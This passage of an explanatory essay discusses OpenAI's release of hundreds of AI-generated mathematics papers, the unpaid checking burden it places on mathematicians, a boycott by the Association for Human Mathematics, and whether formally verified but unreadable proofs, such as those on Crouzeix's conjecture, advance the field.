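OpenAI, quoted by Retraction Watch, defends publishing the results because they "push the frontier of human knowledge" and enable further progress. Withholding the manuscripts would also have left people working for years on problems that already had solutions, and outsiders could not have found the wrong sign. No one has to read the manuscripts, and OpenAI warned readers about errors and withdrew the faulty papers promptly.

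A doctoral student whose thesis problem is on the list has to find out whether the proof is right before doing anything else, and so does the student's adviser. Refereeing has always been unpaid, but it is reciprocal, because people who submit papers also referee other people's. A company that submits 722 papers and referees none leaves a great deal of unpaid work to others. The company gets its publicity on the first day, while a specialist who spends a month confirming a proof gets little credit, since journals rarely publish a report that a proof is correct. The Association for Human Mathematics argues that the industry has chosen mathematics to advertise its products, regardless of the consequences for the discipline.

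The complaint is strongest for the papers without Lean code. OpenAI could have held these back until it had formalised them or paid people to read them, and either step would probably have caught an error that came to light in a day. For the formalised papers, the company has already done much of the tedious part of checking.

Payment would not satisfy the Association, whose members have promised not to sell their labour to AI companies. The boycott could worsen the shortage of readers. A member who sent OpenAI a list of mistakes would arguably break the first commitment, but could publish the list for everyone. A thousand people are a small share of the world's research mathematicians, so the effect on checking will be slight unless many of them come from the same few fields.

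### Does a proof count if nobody understands it?

Some critics would object even if every manuscript were correct. The Association for Human Mathematics writes that mathematical progress "requires human expertise, cultivated through writing and careful thinking", and that automated production therefore undermines it. Kuai Keji reports a more practical complaint, that even the formally verified results are often so obscure and hastily written that mathematicians can neither follow the whole derivation nor extract anything reusable. It adds that Tao warned in September that flooding the profession with results could damage the foundations of the subject, though if the month is right, he was not talking about the October release.

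This view, that a proof nobody understands is not yet knowledge, is too strong. An engineer who uses Crouzeix's inequality to bound the error of GMRES needs to know that the constant 2 is correct, but does not need the proof. People in every science rely on results they could not derive themselves. Normally, though, somebody else could derive them, and in mathematics the reasons a result is true have often turned out to be more valuable than the result.

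Among the papers that followed Jin's proof, Aouichaoui and O'Loughlin's needed only the result. Their method takes any constant that works for all numerical ranges and divides it by γ, so an unreadable proof with a Lean certificate would have been enough. The other four papers by human authors needed ideas from the proofs, either the sampling or the sequence of errors. If Jin, Lorist and Schwenninger had published only certificates, most of the autumn's work on the subject could not have started from them.

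OpenAI's proofs of the complete version have not yet been used that way. Looi cites both preprints but doesn't build on them, preferring a short argument for 3 by 3 matrices that a reader can follow in an hour or two. Specialists will probably work through the general proofs before long, since the same small group has followed everything else on the conjecture. Most of the other problems in the October release have no such group, and universities or OpenAI will have to offer pay or professional credit if they want anyone to explain those solutions.
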